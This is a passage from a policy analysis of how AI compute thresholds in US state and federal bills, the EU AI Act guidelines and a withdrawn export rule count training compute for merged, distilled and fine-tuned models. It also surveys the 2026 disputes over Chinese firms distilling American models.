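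*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) builds a model from separately trained modules instead of blending existing weights. Each owner of a private dataset trains a module alongside a frozen copy of a shared public model. The modules then sit side by side in one larger model, where a router selects which of them process each token. The combined model improved on the public one by 41 per cent on average across 31 tasks and beat earlier merging methods by about 10 per cent. It also did better than a comparable model trained on the pooled data with the same compute.

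### Three ways to count a merge

Making a merge takes almost no compute. If each answer in the search by Akiba and colleagues ran to 300 tokens, the whole search took about 4.5e18 FLOP, less than 1/200,000 of the 1e24 threshold in the running example. *MERGE³* (2025) reports that 1,000 such trials would take about 62 days on one consumer graphics card, and describes a way to shorten the search by scoring each merge on fewer problems. An incremental count, which includes only the compute added by the merge, would therefore never put a merged model over the threshold. A cumulative count, which includes the parents' compute, needs a rule for combining their totals.

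Suppose two publishers each fine-tune A's model with 0.9e23 FLOP. Each derivative has a total of 9.3e23 and is lawful. A third person averages the two and uploads the result. If only the larger parent counts, the merge stays at 9.3e23. If the shared base counts once and both fine-tuning runs count in full, the total is 8.4e23 + 0.9e23 + 0.9e23, or 1.02e24, just over the threshold. Adding the parents' totals counts the base twice and gives 1.86e24.

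Two more cases show how much these counts can differ. In one, twelve hobbyists each fine-tune A's model with 1e20 FLOP, and someone averages the resulting models. In the other, ten companies each use 1.5e23 FLOP to train a module on top of A's model and then join the modules, as in *FlexOlmo*.

| Rule | Two fine-tuned models | Twelve light fine-tunes | Ten large modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger parent only | 9.3e23 | 8.4e23 | 9.9e23 |
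| Shared base once, plus each addition | 1.02e24 | 8.4e23 | 2.34e24 |
| Sum of the parents' totals | 1.86e24 | 1.01e25 | 9.9e24 |

Adding the parents' totals is hard to defend because, in the hobbyists' case, it counts A's training twelve times and puts a barely altered model at ten times the limit. Counting only the larger parent undercounts, because the ten companies could put 2.34e24 FLOP of training into one model without its counted total ever exceeding 1e24. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that a developer could similarly reuse a model below the threshold to get the capabilities of one above it.

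The middle rule counts every training run that shaped the weights, but only once. The total therefore matches the training actually done, and is the same whether one company did it or ten. The European Commission (2025) comes close to this rule in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, where it tells developers to include the compute used to train the weights they merge. The guidelines don't specify whether a shared base counts once or twice, but their general aim is to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, which favours counting the base once.

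The middle rule still overstates some merges. In *Souper-Model*, the equal average of 70-billion-parameter models scored ten points below its best parent, yet this rule would give it the highest compute total in the group. The rule would also count all of a second model's fine-tuning compute, even if the merge took only 1 per cent of its weights from that model. A drafter could ignore parents that contribute less than a minimum share of the weights, but someone would have to choose the minimum, and that share is a poor measure of a parent's influence.

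Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would not count the compute used to make existing open resources. They argue that records of how those resources were made are often inconsistent, and that everyone can already use them without effort. Under this rule, merging two strangers' public models would count as almost no compute. To prevent abuse, they make two exceptions. Regulators may still count what the same developer released openly within, say, the previous six months, and companies in a formal partnership count as one developer. The ten companies would be over the line if they had a formal partnership, but not if they had merely followed each other's releases.

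Their argument is strong for a plain average. Anyone can make the merge once both parents are online, so forbidding its upload prevents little. The argument is weaker when the right settings took a long search to find. Even then, a ban may do little, because the settings can be short enough to publish without any weights. The recipe that raised a Japanese maths score from 30.0 to 52.0 consisted of six numbers, two for each of three models. If a rule does count the base model's compute, the most defensible choice is to count each training run once. A capability rule avoids this arithmetic, but someone has to test the merge itself, because the parents' scores don't predict its score well.

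### Merging under a treaty's definition of training

Only some merging methods would count as training under a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. The treaty, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, defines a training run as a computational process that optimises an AI's parameters using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods", and its examples include large hyperparameter searches that update parameters.

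An evolutionary search over merges seems to fall inside this definition. It uses no gradients, but it searches for settings that improve a score, and those settings determine the weights. The same reasoning covers *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which describes finding an adapter's numbers by Bayesian optimisation, which uses past trials to choose the next one. Plain averaging seems to fall outside the definition because it applies a fixed formula without any search. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) likewise describes merging as combining models "without additional training".

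Some cases fall between these, and a court could decide them either way. Someone might run a small search by trying nine different shares and keeping the best. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to the parameters most important to each parent's task. Its formula is the exact solution to an optimisation problem, so the method optimises the parameters without searching. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes using software to generate adapters instead of training each one.

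The definition could also treat identical files differently. The search by Akiba and colleagues settled on similar weightings for all three parents. Someone who guessed those weightings would have produced the same model without a training run in the treaty's sense. Even where a merge does count as a training run, the search uses so little compute that counting it would hardly matter unless the parents' compute counted too. A definition based on which trained models went into a file, however they were combined, would treat the guess and the search alike.

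## Distillation: capability copied through a model's outputs

A definition based on which trained models went into a file would still not cover distillation, because the student contains none of the teacher's weights. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, which may be probabilities, text or scores for the student's own attempts.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In one form of distillation, the student reads a text and learns to reproduce the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities at each position. The training software tries to reduce this loss, averaged over all positions:

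L = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the probability the teacher assigns to token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero only when p(v) and q(v) are equal for every token.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02, while the student gives them 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The loss is about 0.23. Training reduces it by raising the student's probability for Canberra and lowering the other two, Sydney's most of all. The student therefore learns how much probability the teacher gives each wrong answer, as well as which answer is right.

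This is much more information per attempt than the single score a model gets in reinforcement learning. Alibaba reported in 2025 that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 55.0 to 74.4 on a competition maths test after learning from the probabilities a larger model assigned to each token of its answers. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6 and took about ten times as many GPU hours.

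Closed services rarely give customers the full probabilities, so in practice the trainer has to run the teacher model to get them. A company can do this with its own models, and anyone can do it with an open-weight model.

### Training on the teacher's text

The other common form needs only the teacher's answers. The trainer sends the teacher many prompts, discards the poor answers, and uses the rest for supervised fine-tuning. In the Australian example, the training text contains the word "Canberra" and nothing about Sydney or Melbourne. If the teacher answered the same prompt thousands of times, the share of each answer would approach the probability the teacher assigns it, so the text carries the same information less efficiently.

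Any customer of a closed model can collect its outputs, and a small number can be enough for a training set. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and made 10,750 bilingual examples for training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A developer with such a dataset can train any number of student models without querying the teacher again.

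A teacher model can also help train a student by grading answers. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) says that DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude score answers against a set of criteria, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. The student then trains on its own text and gets only the scores from the teacher. A legal definition that mentions only training on the teacher's text could miss this.

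### What the DeepSeek-R1 students gained

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 together with six smaller students. These were open Qwen and Llama models that the company had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, without any reinforcement learning. For comparison, it also took the base of the 32-billion-parameter student and trained it with reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek gave these scores:

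| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The 32-billion-parameter student reached about nine tenths of its teacher's score in maths and slightly less in the other two subjects. It scored far higher than the same base model trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the base model was capable of reasoning that reinforcement learning alone had not produced. The smallest student reached only about a quarter of the teacher's coding score. A student's size and earlier training therefore limit how much it can learn from a good teacher.

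These models are old by late-2026 standards, and all three tests have short, checkable answers. The results show how much a student model can gain when the teacher's owner does the copying with full access to the teacher.

### The 2026 dispute

Unauthorized distillation became a dispute between governments in 2026. Seetharaman and Arámburo (2026) reported in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* that OpenAI sent the US Congress a memo in February accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American laboratories. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*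 that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting a further 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks.

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It was much more detailed than a similar accusation the White House made in April. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. Moonshot alone allegedly used 18 American models to train Kimi K2 and K3. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese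 AI firms* points out.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic also calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and the American agencies accept that it is common in legitimate work. They object to the scale, the fake accounts and the breach of the providers' terms. A US official told Reuters that, in talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but had made no firm commitment.

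The evidence on how much the student models gained is weaker than the evidence that copying took place. Anthropic counted exchanges and traced accounts, but neither it nor the agencies trained the same model with and without the copied data. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The accusing companies also compete with the accused. The number of exchanges varies widely among the accused companies, and DeepSeek's 150,000 are fewer than the examples it used to train its own small student models in 2025.

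Chinese models' scores are consistent with partial copying. Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic work. The best open models, many of them Chinese, are close to the leading models in software engineering but far behind in scientific research tasks. Copying could explain that pattern, but so could reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks a computer can check. Reuters concludes that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities.

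Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that abilities copied through distillation may not last, since providers are getting better at detecting and limiting it (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Those limits may slow a company that needs fresh answers for each new model, but they don't affect a student model whose weights are already public.

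### Why the compute total barely moves

In the running example, publisher B can take A's model of 20 billion parameters and 8.4e23 FLOP and improve it with a closed teacher. Suppose the teacher uses 200 billion parameters for each token and writes 10 billion tokens. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

2 × (200 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) = 4 × 10²¹ FLOP

B then trains A's model once on all of that text:

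6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

Together these add 5.2e21 FLOP, which raises the total by 0.6 per cent to 8.45e23. If the teacher generated ten answers for every one that B kept, the total would still be 8.8e23. To reach the 1e24 threshold, B would have to collect and train on about 310 billion tokens.

The alleged campaigns were probably smaller than that. If the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba case averaged 2,000 tokens of output, they totalled 58 billion tokens. Generating that much text and training A's model on it would add about 3e22 FLOP, or less than 4 per cent.

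B could cross the threshold only if the count included the teacher's training. If the teacher trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took 2.4e25 FLOP, nearly 30 times as much as A's model. A compromise would count part of this compute toward the student's total, in proportion to the share of the teacher's output that the student trained on. The table assumes that the teacher generates 10 trillion tokens for all its users before its owner retires it, so B's 10 billion tokens are a thousandth of the total.

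| What the count includes | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| A's training and B's training | 8.41e23 |
| The same, plus the teacher's work in writing the text | 8.45e23 |
| The same, plus a thousandth of the teacher's training | 8.69e23 |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 2.48e25 |

The last row has some merit, because B benefits from the training that made the teacher's answers good without doing that training itself. But the row counts B as if it had received all of the teacher's abilities, when it may have copied only one skill. The total would also be the same whether B used ten answers or millions. Web pages now contain a lot of text written with AI, so a model trained on the web has many teachers, most of which its developer can't identify. Applied literally, the rule would put nearly every new language model over the threshold.

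Counting the teacher in full also leads to long chains of teachers. The American agencies allege that DeepSeek used Claude, Gemini and GPT models to produce training data for R1. If so, the small Qwen models distilled from R1 learned indirectly from those models too. When an American company then distils a Chinese model that learned from an American one, the count could include the same training run twice.

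The proportional share avoids these extremes, but only the teacher's owner knows how much text the teacher has generated, and the share is too small to matter here. A compute threshold therefore either ignores what a student learns from its teacher or greatly exaggerates it. Measuring the student's capability would avoid the problem.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried to cover student models in a different way, through the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models, meaning the largest and most capable ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included making a model available for others to copy or modify, so the ban could apply to the release of weights, although the act doesn't ban open weights as such.

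The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a model as a frontier model if it met either of two tests. The first was that training it took more than 1e26 operations and over $100 million of compute. The second was that its developer produced it by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, at a compute cost above $5 million. The second test relied on the link to a large teacher, so nobody had to add up the teacher's compute.

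The first version of the bill, from March 2025, had no minimum cost for the distilled model, so an employee who spent a few hundred dollars on a small experiment with a frontier model's answers could have created another model that legally counted as a frontier model. The $5 million floor fixed that problem but also excluded most student models. DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3e24 FLOP to train, cost $5.6 million in chip time at $2 an hour. At the same rate, B's extra training of A's model would cost about $2,000 and the student's entire training about $1.4 million, so B would be exempt whichever figure a court used.

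The bill defined compute cost as the cost of the "final training run", so whatever B paid for the teacher's answers would not count. American agencies similarly object that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

The definition of distillation had further gaps. It covered only "supervised" learning, so a developer who used the teacher just to grade attempts in reinforcement learning could argue that the clause didn't apply. The student also had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities". The capability requirement excluded models that had merely been trained on some AI-written text, but it may also have excluded a student that matched its teacher only in hacking. The teacher had to be a frontier model under the compute test, so the definition didn't cover a student of a distilled model.

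The duties also applied only to a developer that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a newcomer that distilled one model for $10 million had none. The clause would mostly have covered smaller models that the largest companies distilled from their own models or each other's.

### How the clause disappeared

The amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, dropped the distillation clause. She had signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one. Under the new article, a frontier model is a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) that took more than 1e26 operations to train. That total includes the original training run and later modifications,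 but the definition doesn't mention distillation. The amendment takes effect on January 1, 2027.

National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), published on January 2, still said the act would cover models distilled from frontier models if the company's revenue was above $500 million. A few days later, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reported that the agreed text left distilled models out.

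The legislature gave no specific reason for dropping the distillation clause. The findings at the start of the amendment don't mention distillation, and Hochul's signing memorandum objected only generally that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. Most likely, the clause was dropped when New York adopted California's definitions. According to MultiState, Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's AI safety law, and the compromise took its definition of a frontier model from that law. Experience with the clause can hardly have been the reason, because the original text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, only about a week before Hochul signed the replacement.

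The rewrite removed two other provisions that mattered for student models. The ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk became a duty to assess and report. The other provision, which concerned teacher models, was in the 2025 text and required a large developer to test whether someone could use its model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The new list of topics that a developer's safety framework must cover doesn't include this.

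### How the EU counts synthetic text

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, providers must count the compute they spend on generating synthetic training data towards the student's total, along with pretraining and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. For B, this means adding the 4e21 FLOP that the teacher used to generate the data, as in the second row of the table. B would need to know the teacher's active parameter count to calculate that figure, and the owners of closed models rarely publish it.

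Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm DLA Piper, goes much further. It says that the count for a distilled model includes the compute used to create the original, so that a small version of a large model still falls under the rules. In the running example, this would raise the total from 8.45e23 to 2.48e25 FLOP, above the 1e25 at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, its category for the most capable models.

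The wider reading makes sense when a company distils its own model. The company knows how much compute the original took, and without such a rule it could train a large model, distil it and present the result as a small one. Applying the wider reading to a student trained by an unrelated developer would bring back all the problems in the table's last row. A drafter could reasonably count the teacher's training in full when one company, or several acting together, made both models, and otherwise count only the compute used to generate the text.

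### When the teacher's owner never released anything

The running example now has a fourth party, D, which owns the teacher model. D sells access to the model, has never published its weights, and forbids customers to train competing models on its answers. B trains A's model on those answers anyway and puts the resulting student model online.

The "original developer", in the usual sense, is A, which trained and first published the base model and supplied more than 99 per cent of the student's total compute. But if the student is now dangerous at hacking, the skill may have come from D's model, and A may never have heard of D. D did not publish a base model or agree to what B did. Calling D the original developer would make it answer for a release that it had tried to prevent by keeping its weights private.

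D has some control that A lacks, because it can check who its customers are, look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. Anthropic does all of this, but says that new accounts replace the ones it bans, and that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The American agencies also suggest that providers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that honest customers who fall under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it. A law could require D to take reasonable precautions when it sells access, but that would be a rule about running a service, separate from the ban on publishing weights.

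D's prohibition also has little bearing on whether B broke a release ban. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and American export controls didn't cover it in June 2026, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted. D can mainly rely on its contract with B, if it can identify B. If D had sold B permission to train on its answers, there would be no contract dispute, but the public would have exactly the same model. So a release ban should treat a copy the same way whether or not D permitted it.

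B is therefore the only party that knows both of the student's sources and decides to publish it. B also has reason to hide the teacher, because naming it would mean admitting a breach of D's terms. A rule that depends on identifying the teacher would therefore need other proof, such as D's account records or traces in the student's answers. If the ban depends on what the student can do, a regulator can test the uploaded file without identifying the teacher.

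## How laws and bills count the compute of a modified model

A regulator can test an uploaded file without knowing its history, but can't tell from the file how many tokens the model was trained on. Applying a compute threshold therefore requires records and a rule for which training runs to add up. Several laws and bills already contain such a rule.

Few of these laws and bills ban anything. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 lets a developer publish the weights of a model of any size if it also publishes a report about the model. A large company must also follow its own safety framework. The EU's AI Act mostly imposes duties too, although the European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The nearest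 thing to a release ban is the MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

The counting rules in these texts still matter to a release ban because drafters copy each other. New York took its definition of a frontier model from California. A House bill did too, but with one change that may keep the definition from working.

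### California's cumulative count

SB 53 applies to frontier models and sets the same threshold of 1e26 operations as New York's amended act. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company therefore can't avoid the threshold by stopping at 9e25 operations and treating the next 9e25 as the training of a separate model.

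The clause is much less clear when a stranger does the later training. If we multiply every figure in the running example by 100 to fit California's threshold, A's model took 8.4e25 operations and B's fine-tuning took 2e25, for a total of 1.04e26. Whether B's upload is a frontier model depends on whether A's training counts as part of the upload's "original training run".

The wording supports either answer. A's training could count, because the clause names no owner for the original run and refers to "a" preceding model rather than the developer's own. But "the developer" is the only actor in the sentence, so a court could read the whole clause as covering one company's work on its own series of models. B's total would then be 2e25, a fifth of the threshold. The first reading seems better, because the main definition depends on how much compute went into the model, regardless of who paid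 for it.

That isn't enough to make B responsible. SB 53 places its duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the threshold. A used 8.4e25 operations and B used 2e25. Together they may have made a frontier model, but neither is a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a report on the model or tell the state about an accident involving it.

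A prosecutor could reply that B "used" A's compute by building on A's model, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the counting clause, which already includes the original run. This reading is possible but strained. The legislature also wrote in its findings of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and accepted that those companies' models may need further legislation one day, which counts against the prosecutor's reading. On balance, B's model probably counts as a frontier model under SB 53 but has no frontier developer.

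The same gap appears when the base model is already above the threshold. SB 53 requires only frontier developers to produce a new report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model, a term it does not define. An outside party who uses 1e20 operations to fine-tune a model trained with 2e26 operations and uploads the result does not have to produce a report.

A transparency law can perhaps tolerate this, because the people it exempts would have had little to disclose, but it would defeat the purpose of a release ban. A drafter can avoid it by forbidding anyone to publish a frontier model, with no second definition of who counts as a developer.

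SB 53 also doesn't specify what "computing for" reinforcement learning includes. Suppose B's 2e23 FLOP in the original running example was all reinforcement learning. Generating the attempts takes two of every eight operations, or 5e22 FLOP. B's model totals 1.04e24 FLOP if generation counts, but if only the weight updates count, the total is 9.9e23 and the model is lawful. The natural reading includes generation because it is part of the method, but a ban should state whether it counts.

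Even as a frontier developer, B would have light duties. Its report would have to give a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and its intended uses and restrictions. B would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in danger. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must carry out risk assessments and have a safety framework. Uploading the weights counts as deploying the model, since SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification or copying.

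California has an early chance to fix the clause, because its Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department has to consider whether people can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated the calculation is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The present clause does badly on all three when A and B are strangers, because the answer depends on A's records. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's implementation of the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

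### The FRONTIER Act's circular definition

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced a federal bill whose requirements vary by developer size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026). The counting clause in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) closely follows California's, with the same threshold of 1e26 operations. The main difference is that it has "other substantial modification" where California's has "other material modifications".

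The bill uses "material modification" for a change to a developer's safety framework, which is a document, and "substantial modification" for a change to a model, probably because the drafters wanted to distinguish the two. Unlike California, they defined the second term, but the definition doesn't fit the clause. It defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and it covers only frontier models.

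The clause is circular when applied to B. To decide whether B's upload is a frontier model, a regulator adds the compute of any substantial modification to the compute of A's training. But a change counts as a substantial modification only if the model being changed was a frontier model. A's model wasn't, so B's change can't be a substantial modification.

The definition also concerns the wrong kind of event for counting compute. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning service, releasing a model's weights and adding a feature. Releasing weights uses no training compute, so it adds nothing to the total. The definition makes sense elsewhere in the bill, where a large developer must publish new information about a substantial modification. That duty could apply to a company that first sold access to a frontier model and later put the weights online. The term was apparently written for that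 duty and then reused in the counting clause.

The mistake may not matter for B, because the clause names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately. On the simplest reading, both count in full and B's upload is over the threshold. But the words "or other substantial modification" suggest that the two named methods are examples of substantial modifications. B's lawyer could then argue that fine-tuning counts only when it meets the definition of that term, which fine-tuning a smaller model never does. The total would stay at A's 8.4e25 however much training B added. A company facing a large penalty would make this argument, but B would probably lose, because courts tend to avoid readings that leave a clause with no effect.

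The mistake matters more for modifications outside the two named methods, such as Cursor's long run of training on code, which resembled pretraining. If a court decided that such a run was too large and general to be fine-tuning, only the catch-all phrase could cover it, and the definition prevents that. California's undefined term "material modifications" would cover it easily.

A regulator couldn't fix the definition without Congress. The bill requires the responsible official at the Commerce Department to issue criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days, but only for modifications "to a frontier model". The official can also raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

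In another respect, the bill improves on California's text. It omits the condition that the person "has used" enough compute and defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model with enough compute to meet the threshold. This makes it easier to count A's training against B. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office goes further and describes the total as the original run "and any subsequent substantial modification", without mentioning who made the modification. The sponsors therefore probably intended a full cumulative count. Most of the duties would still not apply to a publisher like B, because they cover only "large" developers, which must have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

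Trahan released a revised version in late 2026. Obernolte, who co-led the first one, is not formally a sponsor. Hashim and colleagues describe the new bill as the least prescriptive of three serious federal proposals, with no binding safety standards, but all three would let the government block dangerous models. That power makes the counting clause more important, because if a law with that power kept the July wording, a company could contest a blocking order by arguing that its model had never become a frontier model.

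One sentence could fix this by defining the total as all computing that anyone used to train the model or any model it was made from, with each training run counted once. This wording doesn't need a term for modifications, and it makes clear whose compute counts.

### Europe's one-third test

The EU's AI Act classifies a model by all the compute behind it, and presumes systemic risk above 1e25 FLOP. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count only the compute used for the modification when deciding whether someone who modifies a model becomes its "provider", the party with duties under the act.

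Under the guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider if its own training used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For A's model, a third is 2.8e23 FLOP. B used 2e23 FLOP, or 24 per cent, so B isn't a provider, even though its model's total compute is above the hypothetical 1e24 FLOP limit.

The Commission considers most modifications too minor to justify a new set of legal duties, so it wants to make a modifier responsible only for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses the share of added compute as a sign of such a change. Under this test, nearly all makers of the small adapters and fine-tuned models common on hosting platforms avoid these duties. A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must document only its own changes, such as the new training data.

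A modifier often can't find out how much compute the original model took, so the guidelines provide fallback figures. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier may use a third of 1e25 FLOP, or about 3.3e24. For other general-purpose models, the modifier uses a third of 1e23, or about 3.3e22. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose above 1e23 FLOP.

The fallback reverses the result for B. If A has published its token count, B compares its 2e23 FLOP with 2.8e23 and is not a provider. If A has kept the count secret and B cannot estimate it, B compares the same 2e23 with 3.3e22, exceeds it about sixfold, and becomes a provider. The fallback is always at least as strict as the real figure, provided the base model is above the level in question. B therefore has a reason to ask A for records, but B can also take on duties only because A did not disclose its token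 count.

The one-third test is easy to apply because B knows how much compute it used. It is also fair in that B answers only for a large contribution. But it has serious weaknesses as a way to identify dangerous derivatives.

A short training run can change a model a great deal. Xiaomi's supervised training multiplied a small model's cybersecurity score more than fivefold. Training A on the same data would add only about 1 per cent to its compute, so a threshold of 33 per cent would miss even a run thirty times as large.

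The permitted amount also grows with the base model. If B added its 2e23 FLOP to a model of 5e23, the share would be 40 per cent and B would become the provider of a model with a total of 7e23. By adding the same run to A's larger model, B makes a model with a total of 1.04e24 and has no duties. To the extent that compute indicates strength, the rule therefore applies only to the weaker of the two results. Someone who starts from a model of 9e24 can add 2.9e24 FLOP, more than three times all of A's training, and stay below a third.

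The two EU counts can also lead to different results. In a version of the running example ten times larger, A's model took 8.4e24 FLOP and B's fine-tuning took 2e24. The total, 1.04e25, is above the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The model A published was below that level, and B added only 24 per cent, so the one-third test alone would not make B the provider of a model that the act presumes to pose systemic risk. The test is only an indicative criterion, so the Commission could still argue that B's change was significant, but B couldn't have known that from the figures.

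When the Commission issued the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold. Within eight months, Cursor's Composer 2 had reached about 300 per cent by the Commission's measure, while the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero and Xiaomi's largest model stayed below 4 per cent. The test therefore distinguishes companies that substantially rebuild a model from those that refine one, roughly as the Commission wanted, but it doesn't identify which models became dangerous.

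### The withdrawn export rule

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that required licences to send the weights of some advanced models abroad. The threshold was again 1e26 operations. In May 2025, days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

The rule offers little help with open derivatives because it covered only unpublished weights. Export controls generally don't apply to published technology, so B's upload would have been outside the rule whether or not the count included A's compute. A company that fine-tuned an open model and kept the result private would have had to work out how much compute counted, but it could have avoided the question by publishing the weights. Under a release ban, the count matters when the company does publish,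 because publication is the act the ban forbids.

### B's model under each rule

The table applies each text to B's model. For the two American texts that use 1e26, it substitutes the hypothetical 1e24 limit, which gives the same answers as keeping 1e26 and multiplying A's and B's compute by 100. The EU rows use the Commission's real figures.

| Text and reading | Compute counted or compared | Is the model over the line? | Does B have duties? |
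|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, A's run counts and B is treated as having used it | 1.04e24 against 1e24 | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53, A's run counts for the model but not for B | 1.04e24 for the model, 2e23 for B | Yes | No |
| SB 53, only the developer's own compute counts | 2e23 against 1e24 | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act of July 2026, fine-tuning counts in full | 1.04e24 against 1e24 | Yes | Few, because B is small |
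| FRONTIER Act of July 2026, fine-tuning must be a "substantial modification" | 8.4e23 against 1e24 | No | No |
| EU guidelines, A's compute known | 2e23 against 2.8e23 | Not what the test decides | No |
| EU guidelines, A's compute unknown | 2e23 against 3.3e22 | Not what the test decides | Yes |
| US export rule of 2025 | None, because the weights are public | Outside the rule | No |

At the existing American threshold of 1e26 FLOP, how to count a modified model's compute is still a mostly theoretical question for open models. Training Xiaomi's largest model further on the scale of Composer 2 would bring the total to about 3e25 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. A release ban with a lower threshold would make the ambiguities in counting matter immediately.

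None of these texts has a fixed limit on fine-tuning compute like the one in SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. None has a distillation clause like the one New York dropped.

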